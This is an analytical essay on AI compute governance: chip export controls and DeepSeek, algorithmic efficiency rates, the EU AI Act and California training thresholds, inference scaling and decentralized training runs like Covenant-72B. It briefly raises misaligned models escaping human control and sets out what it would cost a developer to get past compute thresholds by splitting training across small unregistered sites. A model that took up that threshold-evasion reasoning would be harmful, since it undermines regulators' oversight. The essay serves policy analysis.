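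Serving users takes a lot of compute. In the week to 15 November, V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. If the model is as large as V4-Flash, and if every token needed new computation at two operations per active parameter, serving it that week took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, less than two weeks of serving would take as much compute as the model's main training stage. The compute actually used that week was lower, because servers reuse stored results for repeated text, and other companies may have run some of the copies. A company can therefore have enough chips to train a good model but too few to serve the people who want it.

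Export controls are not the only cause of DeepSeek's compute shortage. DeepSeek doesn't charge ordinary users, though some have asked to pay, and in May it made a 75% price cut on V4-Pro permanent, which is odd in a severe shortage. But money alone would not solve the problem. HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？* relays leaked minutes of a July investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that Nvidia servers pay for themselves in about ten months and that he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price. It also relays Chinese developers' estimate that moving from Nvidia to Huawei chips adds at least 50% to time and cost.

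Gizchina noted at V4's launch that DeepSeek had not disclosed which chips trained the model, though the company had tested some of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The South China Morning Post reported at the same time that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. In *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Hindustan Times expects small developers such as DeepSeek to suffer much more than Alibaba or Tencent, because they have no other business to cover their losses and no comparable stockpile of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek is famous for needing few chips, but its founder wants as many as he can get, which is hard to reconcile with the view that efficiency has made chip controls pointless.

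### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of English text, which test how well a model predicts the next word. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 3x a year (1.8x to 5.3x). In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated 16x to 60x a year in the same month, but it was measuring how fast developers catch up with a capability that somebody else has already reached.

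V3 fits the lowest of these estimates quite well. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and took about 6.4 times less compute, a gain of 2.9x a year. The true gain was larger, since V3 was the better model. But the rate depends heavily on which two models are compared. V3 came out only five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 and beat it with less than a tenth of the compute, which would be a gain of more than 100x a year. The difference was partly due to Meta's choice of a conventional design that uses every parameter for every token.

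The published estimates differ partly because they define "the same capability" differently. A next-word prediction score on a fixed text is a narrow measure, and Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, so their figure leaves out later steps such as the reinforcement learning used to train R1. Tests of finished models include the effects of those steps, but they can also be misleading. V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on several reasoning tests when allowed to reason for longer, which suggests a fourfold saving in training compute, but it does worse on tests of factual knowledge, so the saving doesn't hold there. Some of the apparent saving is also offset when the smaller model is used, because it uses more compute on each answer.

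Catching up is also easier than leading. The first developer to reach a capability spends compute on approaches that fail and often uses more than it needs to. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, can read published methods, and may be able to learn directly from the leader's model. MIRI's much higher numbers are therefore unsurprising, and they can't be used to predict how fast the leading developers improve.

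The gain also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only about 7.9x from all the innovations it tested, at a level of performance that takes a modern model about 10^15 FLOP. The gains are much larger at the scale of today's big models. At the compute levels of 2023, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older network design with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues' average of 3x a year therefore covers a period with two rare jumps, and the next few years may contain another or none.

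To see what these rates would mean for a chip control, suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. The number of years until it needs a hundredth as much is:

log(100) ÷ log(yearly gain) = years

| Yearly gain | Estimate | FLOP needed after one year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6x | Epoch AI | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
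| 16x | MIRI, low | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| 60x | MIRI, high | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 |

A cluster of 750 H100s, just under the US limit on renting to Chinese companies, would need more than ten years for the larger training run but 39 days for one that uses a hundredth of the compute. After such a fall in compute, the limit would no longer prevent a Chinese company from training a model with this capability.

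At Epoch AI's lower limit of 1x, efficiency doesn't improve and the control lasts as long as the chips stay scarce. It would be unwise to plan on that, but the range is wide enough that a government can't know from the best current evidence whether the control will last one year or many. The computing power a dollar buys has also doubled about every two years. Together with a 3x yearly gain in efficiency, this would make the same capability a hundred times cheaper in a little over three years.

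### Learning from a stronger model

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Much distillation is ordinary engineering within one company. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The single model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word toward the specialist's.

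In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress. DeepSeek's technical reports mention distillation only from its own models. V4's method needs the teacher's probability for every possible next word, which commercial services don't normally reveal, so DeepSeek could hardly have used a competitor's model for that step. This doesn't rule out the simpler practice of sending a chatbot many questions and adding its answers to the training data.

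American labs have since cracked down on distillation, and the reaction in China suggests that access to their models was valuable. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen says that the crackdown and the new chip rules together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. According to a widely shared Chinese essay cited by HK01, developers who can no longer learn from frontier models must pay for more of their own data collection and experiments. This doesn't prove the accusations against any particular company.

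Chip controls barely affect distillation, because collecting a stronger model's answers and training on them takes far less compute than building the stronger model. That model's developer can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts and limiting what its service reveals, but it can't do either once it has released the weights. Distillation helps a developer in a race approach what others have already built, but helps much less in overtaking them.

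### Why both sides can cite DeepSeek

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects that people arguing about DeepSeek tend to conflate. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper over time, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model over time.

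Suppose one developer can use 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another can use 10^26, and a new method triples efficiency for both. The smaller developer can now train a model that used to need 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the larger one can train a model that used to need 3 × 10^26. The smaller developer is closer to last year's frontier, but the larger one still has a tenfold advantage in compute.

Critics of export controls emphasize the access effect, because DeepSeek matched American models with a fraction of the compute and others can repeat what it did. Defenders emphasize the performance effect, because DeepSeek published its methods and American developers with many more chips can use them too. Pilz and colleagues also note that the leading developers had stopped publishing their own advances, and that OpenAI, which described GPT-2 in detail in 2019, revealed almost nothing about how it built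 GPT-4. American companies can therefore combine DeepSeek's ideas with their own unpublished ones. The leaders have also raised their spending much faster than everyone else, which widens their lead further.

Both arguments are correct, but they concern different risks. In a race between states, relative position matters most, so a chip advantage keeps much of its value as efficiency improves. The danger from misuse depends on whether a group can reach a certain absolute level of capability, and each year the access effect reduces the compute needed to reach it. Likewise, if misaligned models become able to escape human control at some level of capability, more developers can reach that level each year, including some with small safety teams or none.

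Pilz and colleagues describe cases where the performance effect also stops helping the leader. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful, and smaller developers then catch up. Handwritten digit recognition reached that ceiling in the early 2000s. For a harmful task, the ceiling may be the level at which a model gives enough help for an attack to succeed. The leading developers could use their better models for defense, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues think this may fail in biotechnology, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

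They conclude that oversight of the companies with the most compute can address the most severe risks, but only temporarily. Dangerous capabilities would probably appear first in those companies' models, which would give governments a chance to prepare before others could reproduce them. For the capability in the table, governments would have a little over four years at the slowest of the four rates, and about 13 months at the fastest, before a cluster of 750 H100s could train a model with that capability in 39 days.

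## The EU AI Act's training threshold after reasoning models

Governments also use training compute to decide which AI models to supervise. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 each set a training compute threshold above which stricter rules apply. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, and these can fall below the thresholds. Users can also get more out of a finished reasoning model, a type that appeared in September 2024, by letting it work longer on each answer, and neither threshold includes the compute this takes.

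### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Most of their developers mainly have to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models, have much stricter duties. Capability is hard to measure, so regulators presume that a model is this capable once its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

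According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from any of this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

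Rahman summarizes the two American rules, which used a figure ten times higher.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Fines of up to $1 million |
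| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report the run, disclose cybersecurity and risk management | In effect October 2023 to January 2025 |

Toby Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that California also considers a company's revenue. Unlike training compute, revenue gives some indication of how many people a company can serve. But a rule based on revenue alone would miss a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything.

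Crossing the EU threshold only creates a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. The developer can contest this, but it has to supply the evidence and obey the rules while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The panel is new and held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

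Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A package of amendments took effect that day, but it mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had asked for a new figure, and that tens of models were likely to pass the old one within months. That suggests the threshold is becoming too low. Reasoning models, however, create pressure to lower it, because a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may now match one trained with more.

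### What counts toward the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers must count all compute used directly to update the model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count along with pretraining. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

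Developers may leave out the compute for safety tests, for separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and for any "parent" model they use in distillation. They may also leave out exploratory research that helps only through what the staff learned from it. This is a large omission, because most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

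By the usual formula, the main training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU threshold. Post-training of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would bring the total to the threshold, but V4-Pro stays below it if post-training was as small a share of the total as it was for V3. The guidelines allow a 30% error in a developer's estimate, so an honest engineer could put the model on either side of the threshold.

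The rules are looser for companies that fine-tune somebody else's model, which take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that allows about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, as much as the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3. Post-training has usually needed far less than a third, so a company could teach a published model to reason without taking on those duties. The original developer would still have its duties, but it may not know what the other company did.

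### Capability bought after training

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can notice a mistake and try another approach. Each token it writes takes about two operations per active parameter, so reasoning 100 times longer takes roughly 100 times the compute. OpenAI published charts in which o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning, which counts toward a training threshold, and with more compute spent on each problem, which does not.

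Researchers knew before o1 that inference compute could substitute for training compute. In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that using 10 times more inference compute on a task could help as much as using 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. According to Ord's summary of their work, the gains often levelled off after a few orders of magnitude. Developers have since found ways to use more inference compute before the gains level off. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

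Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the same post-training techniques also let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a company that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data, and the reduction varies between tests.

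OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to find out what a much larger pretraining run would bring. It used ten times as much pretraining compute as for GPT-4, according to the blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. No single cluster was big enough, so OpenAI trained the model on several, as its chief system architect explains in an interview quoted by Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute but was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Another jump like the earlier ones between GPT generations would have taken 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

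A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches the wrong model when applied to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which put it above the threshold, while GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, was below it. OpenAI probably falls under California's law anyway, because the law covers developers that have trained any model above 10^26 FLOP. A company whose only model resembled GPT-5 would not. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models were also below 10^26, using less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's lower threshold would have caught models of that size.

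Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, which added little to the total while post-training was small. Once it makes up much of the total, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6, which OpenAI released a year later, to take more compute than GPT-4.5. The threshold may therefore continue to cover the leading companies' models. It is much less reliable for smaller models whose users are willing to pay for long answers.

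### A smaller model that matches a larger one

Suppose one developer trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, and another trains a model with ten times as much. How much longer would the smaller model have to reason to match the larger one?

If 10 times more inference is worth *g* times more pretraining, the extra inference needed to make up a tenfold gap in training is:

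10^(1 ÷ log *g*)

For *g* = 3, the low end of the 2023 estimate, this is about 125. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27, which implies a *g* of about 5.6.

An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from the smaller model takes 1,000 × 2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. The table also shows how many answers the smaller model can give before the extra inference uses up the 3 × 10^25 FLOP saved in training.

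| Pretraining that 10x inference is worth | Extra inference needed | FLOP per answer | Answers before the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10x | 7.4 × 10^14 | 45 billion |
| 5.6x | 21x | 1.6 × 10^15 | 20 billion |
| 3x | 125x | 9.3 × 10^15 | 3 billion |

Even in the worst case, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 23 seconds to compute one long answer, though real servers are slower and the model doesn't fit on one H100. If each of a service's 100 million users asked 30 such questions, the answers would use up the compute saved in training the smaller model. Someone with only a few hundred hard questions would not come close to using it up, so for them the smaller model is as good as the larger one and cheaper to build.

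Longer reasoning helps most when the model can check its own solution, as in mathematics and programming, or when the work would take a person a long time. It helps less with facts the model never learned. On some tasks, performance stops improving no matter how much inference is added, at least with current techniques. The calculation therefore shows what is possible on favorable tasks, and a model below the threshold could match a larger one at writing software but be well behind it in biology.

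### Where Ord's argument leaves the chips

Ord argues that scaling up inference weakens compute thresholds, since a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. He thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may already outperform a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP. A big training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while inference can be spread over many smaller sites and many more companies. He therefore expects data center monitoring, cloud customer checks and chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI.

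Ord is more convincing about data centers than about chips. A regulator who looks for a few enormous data centers will miss inference that runs in hundreds of ordinary ones. But a limit on the number of chips a country can buy applies wherever it puts them, and long reasoning takes more chips for each running copy of a model.

Once a company has trained a frontier model, the same chips can run "millions" of copies, by Dario Amodei's estimate. Ord points out that if each copy needs 100 times more inference to reach the same performance, the company can run only 1% as many. He also expects the first AI systems that do a job as well as a person to be expensive, possibly more expensive than the person, so they could not spread through the economy at once and researchers would have some time to study them.

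Suppose a government wants a million copies of a V3-sized model working all day, each writing 50 tokens a second:

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 × 37 billion = 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, this takes about 9,250 chips. If each copy has to reason 100 times as much to do the same work at the same pace, it takes 925,000 chips, a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies had in April 2026. Both numbers are minimums, because chips running a model spend much of their time waiting for memory. Smuggling on the scale of known cases could supply 9,250 chips but not 925,000.

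Reasoning models therefore seem to make chip supply more important to states. A rival that has stolen or copied a model still needs chips to use it widely in its armed forces or laboratories. Ord similarly concludes that stealing a model becomes less attractive when most of the cost is in running it.

### Automated research inside a laboratory

Automated AI research also takes many chips. A company that wants thousands of automated researchers has to run them and their experiments, and experiments already take up much of a laboratory's compute. Longer reasoning increases the compute each automated researcher needs. This gives developers with many chips a large advantage over those with few, but it does nothing to restrain the developers that have the chips.

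Ord describes one way inference could speed up research, called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer lets a model reason for a long time to get better answers, trains a new model to give answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory use the method successfully for language models. He thinks it may plateau quickly or need a larger model at each step.

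The EU threshold would count much of this compute, since it goes into generating training data. But the exemption for parent models could let a developer restart the count with each new model in the chain. The European Commission might not accept that reading, though, because it treats everything a developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model.

Ord worries more about secrecy. In his reading, the Act requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market, so a laboratory could go through many rounds of this process before selling anything. Legal opinion has since shifted somewhat. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a product or service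 it provides to others. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might qualify. It is less clear whether a model used only for research on future models would, and that case matters most for the risk from a misaligned system.

### A few hundred questions

Scarce chips would limit misuse that needs a lot of inference, such as a criminal group holding long, convincing conversations with millions of victims. Designing a pathogen is different because one good answer may be enough. Ord says that inference scaling makes stolen and published models less useful to most people, but that someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as getting hold of a chemical or biological weapon, would have more models to choose from.

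The extra reasoning in the worked example takes little hardware. At one byte each, V3's 671 billion parameters need at least nine H100s. Those chips could produce a thousand answers, each with 125 times the usual reasoning, in about 43 minutes of arithmetic. If the servers ran at a tenth of that speed, the job would take about seven hours and cost under $130 at the rent DeepSeek assumed, $2 an hour per chip. No plausible limit on chip sales would prevent computing on this scale.

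The EU's definition of systemic risk is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The threshold was designed for the most advanced models. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches them, and the Commission doesn't treat that as a fixed level. As the best models improve, a model may stop qualifying even though it can still help someone make a weapon.

Ord would keep compute thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also gain from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before the run starts, but can test its capabilities only once the model exists. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference, though this would complicate a rule whose main merit is simplicity.

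Another option is to rely more on capability tests that give the model a large inference budget. The EU could do this through its power to designate models, but California would have to change its law. The EU's code of practice already calls for developers of the most advanced models to take inference into account, but this helps only once the Commission has classified a model. A small model that becomes dangerous after hours of reasoning may look harmless in a quick test, so someone would have to suspect it before testing it at length.

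## Covenant-72B and training spread over the internet

Compute thresholds and limits on clusters rest on the assumption that a large training run needs a large data center, which a government can find. Decentralized training weakens that assumption because developers train one model on many separate groups of chips connected over the ordinary internet, and no single group has to be big enough to attract attention. In March 2026 the company Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters trained this way on about 20 groups of chips at a time. The run was small compared with those of the leading developers, but the method has improved quickly.

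### Why a training run normally stays in one place

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Groups of chips split a batch of text, and each group calculates from its share how every parameter in the model should change. The groups then average their results and make the same change to their copies of the model. No group can begin the next step until the slowest one has sent its results.

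Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the hardware used to train large models. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A fault in one chip can hold up all the others. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

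A home internet connection uploads about 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a calculation of how long a model like DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, would take to train over such connections by the ordinary method. Each site has to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter at every step:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

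14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000 steps

The run would take about 5,000 years. DeepSeek did it in 57 days.

### Sending less, and less often

The simplest way to reduce traffic between sites is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a 2023 method, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps on its own data. It then sends the other sites only the total change. With 500 local steps between exchanges, traffic falls by a factor of 500, and the model is only slightly worse.

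The quality loss grows with the number of sites, because copies that train separately diverge, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

Developers can also shrink each message. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. It rounds each one to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position:

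(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Each message is therefore about 146 times smaller than a full one. A site stores whatever it did not send and adds most of it to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Covenant-72B's sites also took 30 local steps between exchanges, which brings the total reduction to a factor of about 4,400. In Epoch AI's example, the same reduction would shorten 5,000 years to a little over one year.

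Streaming DiLoCo removes much of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model at a time while the chips keep computing. As long as each part arrives before the sites need it, the chips spend almost no time waiting.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, also lets sites continue without waiting for one another, so a failure at one site does not stop the rest. According to Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is ordinary between data centers but far more than a home has. (Google's most impressive comparison, 0.84 gigabits a second instead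 of 198 across eight data centers, comes from simulated runs.)

Large companies also have reason to spread out training, because a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would still be enormous, so a regulator could find them all, but a rule that counts the chips in one building would miss most of the run.

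### What Covenant-72B achieved

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect ran an earlier test of DiLoCo over the internet by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 sites took part, with 112 H100s in total. The chips computed for 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging results, so they were computing about 82% of the time.

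*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run eight times larger, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The run started in September 2025, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*, a post by the same team. Up to 20 sites contributed to each round, and at least 70 participants took part overall. In each round, the sites computed for 20 minutes and exchanged results for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

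Anyone with the right hardware could join the training run. Software called Gauntlet tested contributors' updates on samples of text to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It rewarded useful contributors through the Bittensor blockchain and penalized those who seemed to be copying others' work. A company training in its own data center doesn't need these checks because it can trust its own chips.

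Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. It trailed Llama 2 70B on several other tests. The comparison with Llama does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two models learned from different data and Llama's training used nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 and might find old-fashioned in 2026.

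Covenant-72B also took more equipment than "training over the internet" suggests. Each site needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together rent for about $50 an hour. Going by the chip speeds that Rahman lists, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s. The strictest registration rule anyone has proposed would apply above 16 H100-equivalents, so every site would have had to register. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a vendor's blog post, nevertheless describes the participants as people on home internet connections.

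The figures for the connections aren't quite consistent either. After 146-fold compression, each site's update is about 2 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues assume each site uploads at no more than 110 megabits a second and downloads at no more than 500. At those speeds, uploading the update would take over two minutes and downloading the updates from 19 other sites would take about ten, yet they report 70 seconds for the whole exchange. Perhaps the limits applied to each of a site's eight chips. If so, the connections were much faster than a home's, and on a home connection the chips would have been idle at least a third of the time.

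A model of this size can be built without decentralized training. The 20 sites together had roughly 360 H100-equivalents, about half of what the US rule of November 2026 lets a Chinese company rent in one data center without a license. A single cluster of 750 H100s could have finished the run in about 19 days.

### Runs since then

Several groups have claimed larger models, but parameters are a poor measure of a training run. The table gives compute by the usual formula.

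| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 160 B200s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |

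In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls his company's run the largest yet over the open internet, but it was a test of whether the system worked. The company stopped it after two days to save money, having used less than a six-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but gives no figure for compute. The Bittensor network that produced Covenant-72B announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. A model called Teutonic I, which shares the network's new name, has since appeared on Hugging Face, but nobody has independently reproduced its benchmark results.

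Pluralis-8B is smaller than Covenant-72B but more novel. Each Covenant site held the whole model, so it needed a lot of memory. Pluralis and Orion split the model by layers, so each machine holds only a slice and passes its intermediate results to the next. That lets people contribute a single consumer chip. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, and Avraham and colleagues report that it was 63% as efficient as a centralized cluster of H100s. No participant had the complete weights.

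The later stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating answers for the software to score, which machines can do separately with little communication. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports fine-tuning published models over slow links with results at least as good as uncompressed training. This matters for chip designs that limit communication, because developers now get much of a model's capability from these stages.

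Such networks are also harder to shut down than a company, though not impossible. Covenant AI's founder left Bittensor in April 2026, and according to BlockEden.xyz, other participants restarted the company's projects from its public code. An order to the founder would not have ended those projects. But Covenant-72B's sites exchanged updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service, and Pluralis operated the server that admitted new machines to its run. A government could have stopped either run for a time by acting against one firm.

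### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

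Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training at the frontier is technically feasible but unlikely this decade. A network would have to attract enough chips, and past networks suggest a wide range of possible sizes. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. An AI network that large could do a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's. The computers that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to pay for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Import AI (2026) expects decentralized runs to grow much larger, but probably never to use more compute than centralized ones.

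The runs since INTELLECT-1 have not kept up the 20-fold pace. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute about 15 months later, which is growth of about 5 times a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and an unreported run may be larger. Cruz recalls a leading researcher telling an audience in October 2025 that pretraining over the internet was "like fighting gravity". Such skeptics still have a point, because a data center is cheaper to run and companies that can afford one will keep building them.

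That reasoning depends on data centers being legal. A developer that faces a ban or an inspection has a reason to accept the extra cost, and Rahman examines this case.

### What it would cost to get past the thresholds

Rahman supposes that a developer wants to exceed a compute threshold without any site large enough to need registration. He sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents per site, from a draft international agreement by his colleagues at MIRI. He gives the sites connections of only 100 megabits a second and allows the run two years. His simulator multiplies the raw compute by several factors between 0 and 1:

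compute × loss from infrequent exchange × loss from compression × loss from drifting copies = effective compute

Infrequent exchange reduces training efficiency by 2% to 10%, and compression by about 1%. Drift between copies has the largest effect, and can reduce efficiency by 10% to 85% depending on the number of sites and the size of the model. Splitting the model between sites reduces it further. Because a small site can't hold a large model, the developer also has to train a smaller model for far longer than is efficient, and so gets less capability for the compute.

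For the 10^25 FLOP target, 34 sites each hold 16 GH200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed for two years, they do about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. The losses reduce this to 10^25, and the penalty for the small model reduces it further to 6.4 × 10^24. Rahman estimates the hardware cost for each target as follows.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Worth after quality loss |
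|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

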